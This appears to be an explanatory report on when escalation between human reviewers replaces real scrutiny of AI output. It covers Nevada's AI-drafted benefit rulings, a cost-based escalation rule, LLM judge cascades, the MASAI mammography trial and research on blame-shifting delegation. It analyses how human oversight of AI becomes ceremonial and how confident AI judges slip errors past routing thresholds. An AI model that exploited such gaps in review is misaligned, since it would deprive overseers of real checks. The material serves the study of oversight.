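# When Escalation Replaces Scrutiny in Human Review of AI Output

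## What escalation is, and when it stands in for review

In human review of AI output, a person examines what an AI system has produced before an organisation acts on it. The reviewer can usually approve or reject the item, and many systems also allow escalation, which means sending the item to another reviewer to decide. Escalation is often good judgment, but it can also put two reviewers' names on an item that neither has read carefully. The two cases look much the same on file, since both leave a record of a referral and a decision.

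### One item, from draft to decision

When someone in Nevada appeals an unemployment benefits decision, a state referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a plan to have an AI tool run by Google draft the ruling. The tool would process the hearing file and check it against Nevada law, and a referee would have to sign the result. Officials said the tool would take five minutes to draft a ruling, compared with ten minutes to several hours for a person, and an agency spokesperson said the human check could add ten to thirty minutes. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed information in the documents. The agency's director said it had fixed these faults. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports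 that a referee who agrees with the draft signs and issues it, while one who disagrees revises it and the agency investigates the discrepancy.

Nevada's referees can approve or edit an AI draft. The University of Kent blog post *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* imagines an AI system for student enquiries that gives staff a third option, to refer. Suppose Nevada's referees had that option too, and a man who quit a job in a care home appeals. The AI draft denies him benefits because he left voluntarily, but it omits a letter in his file complaining of unsafe staffing, which might count in law as a good reason to quit.

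The first reviewer, who may escalate the case, could read the file, find the letter and revise the ruling. She could find the letter, be unsure how the law applies to it, and refer the case with a note asking that question. Or, with forty cases waiting, she could notice that this file is long and press "refer" without a note.

In that last version, the second reviewer, the person who receives the item next, opens a case marked as referred. He assumes his colleague has compared the draft with the file, so he reads the draft for its legal reasoning, finds it sound as far as it goes, and approves. The denial goes out. The record now holds a draft, a referral and an approval, with two names and two times, and an auditor would count two human reviews even though nobody has read the letter. The case lacked scrutiny, which means examining the item itself closely enough to find an error, rather than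 recording that a review took place.

### Three arrangements that look alike

Several arrangements put a second person in front of an item, and people easily confuse them.

In escalation by choice, the first reviewer opens the item and decides to send it on. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) studied professional fraud analysts who reviewed purchases from a large online merchant this way. An analyst could approve a purchase, decline it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who would typically do more research or contact the customer.

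A rule or a score can also send a case to a human reviewer. The fraud analysts saw a purchase mainly because a model had given it a middling risk score. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the merchant's system automatically approved everything under 500 (82.1% of transactions), declined everything over 617 (3.2%) and sent the rest to people. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a similar design for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. The department's public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a classifier that assesses the risk of each request before payment, and UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that a caseworker reviews the claims the classifier flags. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, can also trigger a review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research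 Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic in which agents checked in with their users more often as tasks became more complex.

In a routine double check, every item gets two checks, whatever the first reviewer thinks of it. A process can involve two people without being a double check. Nevada's plan involves two state workers, who might both check each item or might each do a different job. An audit is also different. In the American unemployment system, federal and state quality teams examine a random sample of eligibility decisions each quarter (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). Those teams review the sampled decisions only after they have been made, and do not review the rest.

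The distinction matters because it affects what the second reviewer can infer when an item arrives. If a colleague escalated it, something about it presumably troubled somebody. If a score routed it, perhaps nobody has read it yet. In a routine double check, the reviewer can infer nothing from its arrival, since every item is sent. When an inbox mixes these items without labels, the reviewer has to guess whether anyone has looked at them, and an assumption that is reasonable for one item can be wrong for the next.

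### When escalation replaces scrutiny

Escalation replaces scrutiny when the first reviewer has not examined the item and passes on no finding, and the next reviewer assumes that the item was examined. All three conditions are necessary. If Nevada's imaginary first reviewer had written "I have not read the file", her colleague would have known to start from the beginning, and the referral would only have taken some extra time. If she had written nothing but he always read referred files from the first page, he would have found the letter. If she had read everything but forgotten to write a note, the file would have had one real examination, although the result would not have reached him.

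The second reviewer's assumption may cover only part of the item. In the example, he checked the legal reasoning and took only the comparison with the file for granted. A partial assumption is probably harder to catch than a complete one, because he can truthfully say that he reviewed the case.

Psychologists have named some of the pressures involved. Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could act too. A first reviewer may feel it because there is a second, and the second because there was a first. Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, instead of checking for oneself. It can affect both reviewers at once because both read the same fluent draft.

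The definition reflects a wider distinction between ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, and substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence, the uncertainty and the reasoning. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, draws this distinction and notes repeated warnings in the literature that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the output reads well enough. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found something similar in recruitment. Employers told it that hiring managers looked at automated scores and chose candidates manually. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates, so they rubber-stamped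 those scores or did not intervene at all.

A reviewer who approves output without scrutinizing it is at least on record as having given a verdict. If they escalate it instead, they give no verdict, and the second reviewer's verdict relies partly on checks nobody did.

### Why a reviewer sometimes ought to escalate

Escalation can still be the right choice. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists conditions for effective oversight, drawn from earlier work: the overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgment, the power to intervene effectively, and intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. Many first reviewers lack one of these through no fault of their own. A junior caseworker may not know the case law on unsafe workplaces, may have no authority to overturn a denial, or may have no way to phone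 the employer. Approving or rejecting the draft would then be a guess.

Chiodo and colleagues also examined a published set of design patterns for human involvement and found none in which the person aborts the task instead of correcting it. Such designs in effect require the reviewer to be as good at the original task as the machine, when it might be enough to recognise that something has gone wrong. Escalation allows a reviewer who can see that a ruling does not fit its file, but could not write the correct one herself, to refer it to someone else.

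An earlier experiment with the fraud study's analysts let them only approve or decline purchases, even when they were unsure. Amarasinghe and colleagues added escalation because analysts have that option in their real work. Their results differed from the earlier ones in several ways, but they had also changed other things, including the share of fraudulent purchases (15% instead of an artificial 50%), so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of escalation.

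The law firm Stevens & Bolton gives a related test in its summary of updated ICO guidance on automated decisions. Under this test, the person deciding must have real authority, understand what the automated result is based on, and be able to challenge or override it. If the first reviewer meets none of these conditions and the second meets all of them, escalating is the only honest thing the first can do. Whether the second review is worthwhile is a separate question.

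Some good escalations involve no scrutiny by the first reviewer. A referee who opens a file and finds her neighbour's name on it should stop reading and pass it on. This doesn't fit the definition above because her attached note, "conflict of interest, not examined", makes it clear to her colleague that she hasn't reviewed the file.

### Signs that tell them apart

Because every escalation uses the same button, an outsider has to look at what the first reviewer sends with the item. The most useful sign that she reviewed it is a stated reason that could apply only to that item, such as "the draft ignores the staffing letter, and I do not know whether it amounts to good cause," rather than "complex case," which could describe anything. Another sign is a provisional decision, meaning what she would do if nobody else were available ("I would allow the appeal"), because it commits her to something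 a colleague can later find to be right or wrong. A third is a record of which documents she opened, which law she checked, and what she left unread. Referral forms tend to omit what she left unread, though the second reviewer most needs to know it.

All of these signs can mislead. A reviewer can pick a reason from a menu without reading the item, or copy the AI's draft into the box for her own provisional decision, and a log of opened documents doesn't show whether she read them. A careful reviewer in a hurry may also write very little, and so appear not to have examined the item. A reviewer who hasn't looked at the item would find it much harder to write a provisional decision that differs from the AI's draft and gives a reason that refers to a particular page.

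The design of the screen affects what reviewers record. According to the University of Kent post, a system steers people towards approval when approving takes one click and rejecting takes extra steps or a written reason. By the same reasoning, a "refer" button that requires no explanation, next to a "reject" button that requires a paragraph, encourages empty referrals. The signs also don't show whether the receiving reviewer can act. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists the ways in which a workflow can include a person to no purpose, and these can apply to a second reviewer as easily as to a first: the person sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work, or lacks the authority to stop it.

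### The gap in the direct evidence

A direct test would let reviewers of AI output escalate items, then measure how closely they examined each item before escalating it and how closely the next person examined it. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The fraud study comes closest. Three analysts reviewed 500 real past transactions in each of several conditions. They escalated 5.9% (about 30) when they saw only the transaction data, and 2.2% (11) when they could also see the model's risk score. They always did the data-only condition first, so practice may explain part of the drop. The average time per decision also fell, from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds, but most of that drop is not evidence of reduced scrutiny. The study added an assumed 600 seconds for each escalation, so the lower escalation rate accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The analysts' own working time fell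 by perhaps six seconds.

The study also gives a reason not to treat an escalation rate as a measure of doubt. When the researchers showed analysts explanations of the score that used random or irrelevant details, the analysts reported less confidence than with genuine explanations and rated the information as much poorer, but they did not escalate more (1.2% and 1.6%). The analysts reported which data they had used for each decision, but the main findings do not separately report the evidence consulted or time spent on escalated items. No senior analyst reviewed those items, and the researchers assumed that one would always reach the correct decision. That may be a fair approximation for an analyst who can contact the customer, but it leaves the second review, which is half of the problem, unexamined.

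Other experiments address the question only indirectly. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who made decisions with AI advice could ask for second opinions. When those opinions mostly agreed with the AI, asking for them reduced over-reliance on it without making people distrust it when it was right. The researchers suggest this happened partly because people asked more often on tasks where the AI was wrong. This is encouraging evidence that people can sense when they need help, but the participants still made the decisions themselves, whereas escalation is tempting because it lets a reviewer hand the decision to someone else. Magesh and colleagues ran a randomised trial with Colorado benefits staff and recorded how they edited AI-drafted questions to claimants. This is a good measure of engagement with a draft, but the staff were writing questions, not settling or referring cases.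 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a large study of how often people stop a dangerous command, but it counted only whether they approved or blocked it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) examines how often an AI agent's actions should go to a human, but it models the human instead of observing real reviewers. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that most independent evaluations of human oversight in their field also took place under simulated conditions.

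Most of the evidence about second reviewers therefore comes from routine double checks and from research in other fields on bystanders, effort in groups, people who monitor automated systems, and staff who handle streams of alerts. This evidence transfers imperfectly and could make escalation look either better or worse than it is. In a routine double check, the first reviewer normally has to record a verdict. A reviewer who escalates does not, and so may do less checking than the double-check findings suggest. But an escalated item also arrives with a hint that something is wrong, and a second reviewer who takes the hint may look harder than one working through a long run of ordinary items.

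## When escalating is the right decision

A first reviewer who still has doubts after reading an item can decide whether to escalate it by comparing the expected losses from approving, rejecting and escalating it. The right choice depends on how good the next review will be as well as on how doubtful she is.

### The rule

Suppose an item is faulty with probability p. Approving it has an expected loss of p times the loss from missing a fault, and rejecting it has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from rejecting a sound item. Escalating it always takes up the second reviewer's time, and that reviewer will sometimes decide wrongly, so the expected loss is the value of that time plus the expected loss from those errors. The first reviewer should pick the option with the lowest expected loss.

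Write M for the cost of a miss, F for the cost of a false rejection, r for the price of the second review, and e for the chance that the second reviewer gets the item wrong. Assume for now that e is the same for faulty and sound items. The expected costs are:

- Approve: pM
- Reject: (1 − p)F
- Escalate: r + e × (pM + (1 − p)F)

Escalating is cheapest when p lies between these limits:

- Lower limit: (r + eF) / ((1 − e)M + eF)
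- Upper limit: ((1 − e)F − r) / (eM + (1 − e)F)

She should approve the item herself below the lower limit, where it is so likely to be sound that escalating isn't worthwhile, and reject it herself above the upper limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, she should never escalate.

For Nevada's imaginary referee, suppose that issuing a faulty ruling costs 100, redoing a sound draft costs 20, and a colleague's review costs 2. The units could be dollars or minutes, since only the ratios matter. If she could not escalate, she would approve any draft with less than a one in six chance of being faulty and reject the rest. With escalation, her choice depends on the colleague:

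| Second reviewer's error rate | Cost of escalating | Escalate when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2% and 90% |
| 10% | 4 + 8p | 4.3% and 57% |
| 30% | 8 + 24p | 10.5% and 27% |
| 50% | 12 + 40p | never |

For a draft with a 12% chance of being faulty, approving costs 12 and rejecting costs 17.6. Escalating costs about 5 if the colleague errs 10% of the time, about 11 at 30%, and nearly 17 at 50%. The reviewer should therefore escalate to either of the better colleagues, but approve the draft herself if the only one available errs half the time. With these costs, escalating is not worthwhile for any draft once the colleague's error rate reaches 44%. The fraud study assumes a senior analyst who never errs, which corresponds to the top row of the table, where escalation looks most attractive.

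A reviewer's overall error rate can hide the fact that he catches no faults. A colleague who approves everything never rejects a sound draft but misses every faulty one, so the expected loss from escalating to him is 2 + 100p, which is always 2 more than from approving the draft directly. Yet if only 5% of the drafts he sees are faulty, his overall error rate is 5%, lower than the careful colleague's 10%. To apply the rule, an organisation needs to know how often the second reviewer catches faults, separately from how often he is right overall.

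### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

Machine learning researchers have studied the same choice for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys classifiers that can decline to answer, an idea that Chow and Hellman each examined in 1970. In this literature, "reject" means that the system declines to decide and may hand the item to a person, so it corresponds to escalating an item rather than turning it down.

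Chow's rule assigns a penalty, c, to declining. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states that the system should decline whenever the expected loss from its own prediction is at least c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two categories, with a penalty of 1 for a mistake, in which the system should decline when the probability of either category lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the system answers only when it is more than 80% sure. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that c has to be below 0.5, because a random guess between two categories has an average penalty of 0.5.

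The escalation rule becomes Chow's rule if both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1 and the second reviewer never errs. If the second reviewer does err, the error rate is added to the expected loss from escalating. For example, if the review itself carries a loss of 0.05 and the second reviewer errs 15% of the time, the expected loss from escalating is 0.20. When a miss is worse than a false rejection, as in the Nevada example, this expected loss also rises with p, because the second reviewer's mistakes do more harm on average when items are likely to be faulty.

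Hendrickx and colleagues note that researchers usually treat the cost of escalating as constant, although in reality it may vary. In "learning to defer", developers account for this variation by training the system on a particular person's past decisions as well as on the correct answers, so that it learns where that person does better than the machine. Suppose a senior referee errs on 10% of disputes about quitting and on 30% of disputes about overpayments. With the costs above, a draft with an 8% chance of being faulty is worth sending to her if it concerns quitting (an expected cost of 4.6, against 8 for approving it), but not if it concerns an overpayment (9.9 against 8). Human reviewers often know which kinds of dispute their colleagues judge well, but they can't use that knowledge when a shared queue assigns items to whoever is free.

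### The first reviewer's estimate

The rule needs a calibrated p, meaning that about one in ten of the items a reviewer gives a 10% chance of being faulty should turn out to be faulty. If the true chance is 10% and she believes it is 3%, she will approve a draft at an expected loss of 10, when escalating it to a good colleague would have reduced that to 4.8. Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that it no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each category.

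Nobody has measured, in the way the rule requires, how well calibrated people are when they escalate AI output, but there is now good evidence on LLM judges, which are language models that grade the output of other AI systems. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a cheap judge that gives a verdict and a probability but no explanation. If the probability reached a threshold, the verdict stood. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra, a stronger and far more expensive model, judged the item without seeing JEV's answer.

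JEV was right more often when it was more confident. Across 4,850 benchmark items, it was right on 55.1% of those where its confidence was below 0.6 and 97.8% of those where it was 1. On 1,610 new comparisons, with a threshold Li and colleagues had fixed in advance, the system escalated 31% and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. To set a threshold, they recommend running both judges on about 100 labelled items from the intended task, then choosing the cheapest threshold that loses no more than two points of accuracy on a pessimistic estimate. This limits the number of errors without assigning a cost to each one. They note that if those costs were known, the threshold would follow from them, as in Chow's rule.

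The method fails when the first judge is confident but wrong. When the worse of two answers was more elaborately written, 7.9% of JEV's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% on easy pairs. On general prose with no reference text to check against, its average confidence was 0.91, but it agreed with human labels only 53.5% of the time, and no confidence threshold could have separated its good verdicts from its bad ones. A human reviewer reading a fluent draft ruling may have a similar problem, because she escalates only what troubles her and her colleagues never see the faults that don't.

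*Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a system that formally guarantees a user-chosen level of agreement with human judgments. It passes items from cheaper models to stronger ones and gives a verdict only when it is confident enough to keep to that level. On one set of chatbot comparisons, it guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the items. The guarantee covers only agreement on the items it judges, so somebody still has to decide what to do with the rest.

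A small technical change can also greatly alter how many outputs a threshold flags. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight reasonable versions of the set-up. Every version agreed with human coders on 68% to 70% of the questions. Yorke then flagged any output with a score below 0.99 for human review, which amounted to between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the version.

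In Yorke's default version, the rule flagged 36% of outputs, and the rest agreed with the human coders 83.6% of the time, against 69.6% for all outputs, so the score helped. In a version where the model reasoned before answering, the rule flagged 0.9%, and the rest were hardly more accurate than the whole set. The procedure may have read the score before the model reached its final answer, which would make the score a poor measure of confidence. The routing was also hypothetical, with no human reviewers. Even so, a public body with a written policy of sending uncertain outputs to people could lose nearly all of its human review by changing a prompt, without changing the policy.

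### The second reviewer's advantage

The error rate in the rule is the second reviewer's error rate on the items that get escalated, which are usually harder than average for everyone. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 was right on 90.0% of all items. With a threshold of 0.9, it was right on only 75.0% of the 1,106 items that JEV would have escalated, compared with 67.7% for JEV itself. Some of that drop comes from mistakes in the benchmarks' answer keys, which were common among the low-confidence items. But an organisation that used the 10% error rate to plan its escalations would still be too optimistic. In the Nevada example, an error rate of 25% shrinks the range for escalation to between 8.8% and 32.5%.

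A second reviewer also has to make different mistakes from the first. On a set of difficult questions, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors and repeated the other 15, so escalating from one model to the other could not have fixed those 15.

Whether the second reviewer can do better depends partly on why the first one is unsure. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the available information doesn't settle the answer or the model can't capture the pattern, from novelty, where the item is unlike anything in the model's training data. Novelty is a good reason to escalate to someone with more experience, but ambiguity is a good reason only if the next person can find out more or interpret the file better. If the care home worker's letter about unsafe staffing had never reached his file, a senior referee reading the same file would probably be just as unsure, but one with the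 authority to phone the employer might learn more.

Finally, the price of 2 assumes that the second reviewer has time to spare. If he has a backlog, each escalation also delays other cases or makes him hurry. In the Nevada example, with a 10% error rate, raising the price to 6 narrows the range in which escalating is right from 4.3–57% to 8.7–43%. If he hurries, his error rate also rises, which narrows the range further. The right threshold therefore depends on the length of the queue, which the first reviewer may not be able to see.

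### How much to check first

The rule does not require the first reviewer to have read anything. If 5% of the drafts are faulty and she opens none of them, her best estimate is that each draft has a 5% chance of being faulty. That is just inside the range for escalating to a colleague who errs 10% of the time. Sending every draft on unread would give an average loss of 4.4 per draft, compared with 5 for approving them all.

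Reading drafts first is usually better than escalating them all. Suppose a quick look costs 1 and divides the drafts into two groups. Nine in ten seem fine, and 1% of these are faulty. The rest look wrong, and 41% of these are faulty. If the first reviewer approves the first group and escalates the second, the average cost falls to about 2.6, including the look, and her colleague receives a tenth as many drafts. Her scrutiny is valuable because it concentrates her colleague's time on the drafts that need it.

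*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long such a look should last. It treats checking as a search in which a fault, if there is one, takes k minutes to find on average. The chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/k), so each extra minute adds less than the one before. A fault that the checker finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that the checker misses means c minutes lost later. Checking saves time overall only if the share of faulty drafts, q, is above a break-even rate, b = k/(c − R). Above that rate, the best checking time is k ln(q/b) minutes.

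In Lijo's example, a fault takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it escapes, so checking is worthwhile only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. If one draft in ten is faulty, each should be checked for about 12 minutes. Whenever the AI's error rate is above 0.85%, 0.85% of the drafts a worker passes will be faulty if they check for the best length of time. Better AI therefore shortens the checking but doesn't reduce the share of passed drafts that are faulty until it is good enough to need no checking. Showing with 95% confidence that it is that good would require checking 352 drafts and finding no faults.

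In this model, too much trust does more harm than too little. A worker who overestimates the AI's reliability by a factor of ten saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once escaped faults are counted. A worker who underestimates it by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. The model also predicts that too much trust never makes the work slower or more accurate. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer that checked figures in company briefs. When told that the drafter erred ten times less often than it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The experiment involved no people. The model's exact formulas depend on its assumption about how quickly checking finds faults, but the prediction holds without it.

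Lijo's model has no second reviewer, but adding one shows why escalation can weaken the first check. Suppose every draft goes on to a colleague who catches nine in ten of the remaining faults, each of which then takes 10 minutes to repair. A fault that the first reviewer passes on now takes up 69 minutes on average instead of 600. The break-even rate rises tenfold, to 8.5%, and the best length for the first check of a draft with a one in ten chance of being faulty falls from 12 minutes to less than one. Such a brief check is sensible only if the colleague is thorough. If he catches nine in ten, 0.85% of drafts still go out with faults, as before, but the share rises to 8.5% if he catches none because he assumes that the first reviewer has already looked.

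### Choosing which mammograms get a second reader

The largest test of routing cases by score comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to a group in which an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI group, two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

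In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported that 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group were among the 2,875 examinations that the AI scored 10, or one in 14. Among the 30,464 examinations that it scored 7 or less, radiologists found six cancers, or about one in 5,000. A second reading takes similar effort in either group, but it is far more likely to prevent a missed cancer in the higher-scoring one.

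For the full trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reported that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that using AI reduced the number of readings by 44.2%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted the cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years, and found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

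Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer cancers between screenings, 82 with AI against 93 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did establish that the AI arrangement was not worse by more than the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the arrangement's effects on deaths and on the treatment of harmless cancers remain unknown. England has since launched a larger trial of AI in breast screening, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

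MASAI is strong evidence that a screening service can reserve second readings for the cases most likely to need them, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the routing. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images, and the radiologists knew each examination's score. The researchers wanted the score to make radiologists look harder at high-risk images and recall fewer women with low-risk ones. Any second reader could also see the first reader's assessment.

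Radiologists in the trial could also choose to escalate a difficult examination to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists would decide together. Lång and colleagues had worried that radiologists reading alone would be anxious and refer more cases, but the share of examinations that went to a meeting did not change.

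## Why reviewers escalate more than the case warrants

The escalation rule is based on what the organisation stands to lose, but a wrong decision can also hurt the reviewer. She may be reprimanded, or know that she sent a wrong ruling to a man who needed the money. If escalating shifts most of these risks to a colleague, she has a reason to escalate items the organisation would prefer her to decide.

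### The rule from the reviewer's side

Keep the costs from the Nevada example: 100 for issuing a faulty ruling, 20 for redoing a sound draft and 2 for a colleague's review. Suppose the first reviewer takes full blame for her own errors, in proportion to their cost, but only a fifth of the blame for errors her colleague makes after she escalates. His time costs her nothing. Escalating costs her 0.2, for a few clicks and some slight awkwardness. Her expected costs, where e is again the colleague's error rate, are:

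- Approve: 100p
- Reject: 20(1 − p)
- Escalate: 0.2 + 0.2 × e × (100p + 20(1 − p))

| Second reviewer's error rate | Escalating is best for the organisation when p is between | Escalating is best for the reviewer when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% and 90% | 0.2% and 99% |
| 10% | 4.3% and 57% | 0.6% and 90% |
| 30% | 10.5% and 27% | 1.5% and 75% |
| 50% | never | 2.4% and 64% |

Suppose a draft has a 2% chance of being faulty, and the colleague who would review it if it were escalated errs 10% of the time. Approving the draft has an expected loss of 2 for both the organisation and the reviewer. Escalating it has an expected loss of about 4.2 for the organisation but only about 0.6 for the reviewer.

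The low burden of escalation on the reviewer explains part of the gap. If she bore a burden of 0.2 but kept all the blame for her colleague's errors, she would escalate to the careful colleague when p was between 2.4% and 64%, and never to the one who errs half the time. The second colleague becomes acceptable only because she shares the blame with him, since a fifth of the blame for a 50% error rate weighs the same to her as all of the blame for a 10% error rate. With the blame shared, she would even escalate to a colleague who approves everything, for any p between about 0.3% and 50%, although this is always worse for the organisation than letting her approve the draft herself.

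Blame also affects whether a reviewer reads the draft. In the earlier example, a quick look added a loss of 1 and sorted the drafts into a large group that seemed fine, of which 1% were faulty, and a small group that looked wrong. A reviewer whose lower limit for escalating is 0.6% would escalate both groups, so looking would not change her decision. Escalating an unread draft with a 5% chance of being faulty gives her a loss of about 0.7, compared with 1 for the look alone. The organisation then loses 4.4 per draft instead of 2.6.

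The one-fifth share and the burden of 0.2 are invented, but any share below one and any burden below the real one will widen her range. A high private burden narrows it. If her manager treats every referral as a sign of incompetence, so that escalating carries a burden of 10 for her, she will escalate to the careful colleague only between about 11% and 44%, which is too rarely.

### Choices that people hand over

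In 2016 Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham published seven experiments on when people delegate decisions, which they summarised in *Research gives insight into why delegation occurs* (The Irish Times). Participants faced with choosing meals, hotels, investments or tasks were two to three times as likely to delegate when the choice affected someone else and the options were unappealing.

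Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes two of the experiments. In one, participants imagined booking a hotel for their own or their boss's business trip, and could leave the choice to an office manager. They delegated more often when the room was for the boss, especially when the hotels had two stars instead of five. In the other, all the hotels were unappealing, and some participants learned that the boss would never know who had chosen. These participants delegated less than those whose boss would know, but still more than people booking for themselves. Delegation therefore comes partly from fear of blame and partly from discomfort at being responsible for someone else's bad experience.

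The researchers also tested other ways of avoiding a choice, such as delaying it or flipping a coin, but people did not favour these in the same way when choosing for others. If participants had mainly wanted to escape a difficult decision, flipping a coin would have been enough. However, someone who delays a booking still has to make it, and someone who flips a coin has nobody else to answer for the result. A referee's name likewise stays on a case she leaves pending, but may not stay on one she escalates.

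People's choice of delegate fits this explanation. Steffel's *With great power, comes great responsibility* describes an experiment in which the available co-worker either had relevant expertise or did not. People preferred the expert overall, but when the options were unappealing, they also delegated to a co-worker with no expertise if he could take the blame. They avoided delegating to people of lower status, and were less willing to delegate if they would remain officially responsible. The private version of the rule predicts this pattern, because a reviewer who bears little of the blame has little reason to care how often her colleague is right.

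In *Delegating Decisions* (2017), Steffel and Williams studied choices people make for themselves and distinguished disappointment, which people feel when a result falls short, whoever caused it, from regret, which they feel when they were responsible for the choice. In the experiments, expecting either feeling contributed to delegation, but only expected regret led to it directly. This makes sense, since delegating shifts responsibility for the result without necessarily improving it. In a pilot study, 196 people imagined disliking an ice cream and rated their own responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated it at 5.91 if they had chosen the flavour and 4.52 if they had let the server choose. Even when the server chose, they held themselves more responsible than the server, so delegating relieved them of only some of the responsibility.

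People delegated more when a decision was harder. In one experiment, students chose one of two pairs of earphones to keep. When the pairs were similar, 28% let the experimenter decide, compared with 11% when they were clearly different. In another, students imagined having a neck injury and deciding whether to have surgery. Of those who read about the options in medical jargon, 38% left the decision to the doctor, compared with 20% of those who read the same facts in plain language. Afterward, 41% of the jargon group answered all three questions about the text correctly, compared with 72% of the other group. Steffel and Williams think the jargon group paid less attention because they could delegate. That would closely resemble escalating a case without reading it, but every student could delegate, and jargon may simply be harder to remember.

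By contrast, the importance of the decision had no detectable effect. In a scenario about choosing a new doctor, 44% of participants delegated a difficult choice and 29% an easy one, but whether the choice was binding for a year or easy to reverse made no reliable difference. Under the escalation rule, importance should matter, because if both kinds of error in the Nevada example were a tenth as serious, no draft would be worth a careful colleague's time. But the finding is weak evidence that people ignore importance, since participants rated the binding choice only slightly more important than the reversible one (4.93 against 4.56 out of 7).

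### Whether the blame really moves

A reviewer who expects escalation to protect her might be wrong. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this with students in Zurich who played for real money. In each group of four, the first player could split 20 points fairly, with 5 each, or unfairly, with 9 each for himself and a second player and 1 each for the other two. He could also leave the choice to the second player, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the two players who stood to lose could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

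First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the delegate chose the unfair split, they lost only 1.31 and the delegate lost 3.96. When the delegate chose the fair split, the first player lost almost nothing, so people did not punish delegation in itself. Delegating was the most profitable option, earning first players an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly.

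The first players seem to have foreseen this. Of them, 17% delegated when punishment was impossible and 56% when it was possible. Each version had only about 35 first players, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. In another version, groups played ten rounds with changing partners, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. The players who could punish did not become harsher towards delegators with experience.

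These results also give an estimate of how much blame stays with the person who delegates. Delegators got 31% of the punishment they would have received for choosing unfairly themselves. If the share is 31% instead of one fifth, the Nevada reviewer would escalate to the careful colleague between about 0.8% and 85%, and to the one who errs half the time between about 4% and 52%. The private range shrinks a little but remains far wider than the organisation's.

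Some first players could delegate to a die instead, with a 40% chance of an unfair split. When the split was unfair, they lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when they chose it themselves. Delegating to a die therefore reduced the blame on first players, though much less than delegating to a person did. This qualifies the earlier finding about coins.

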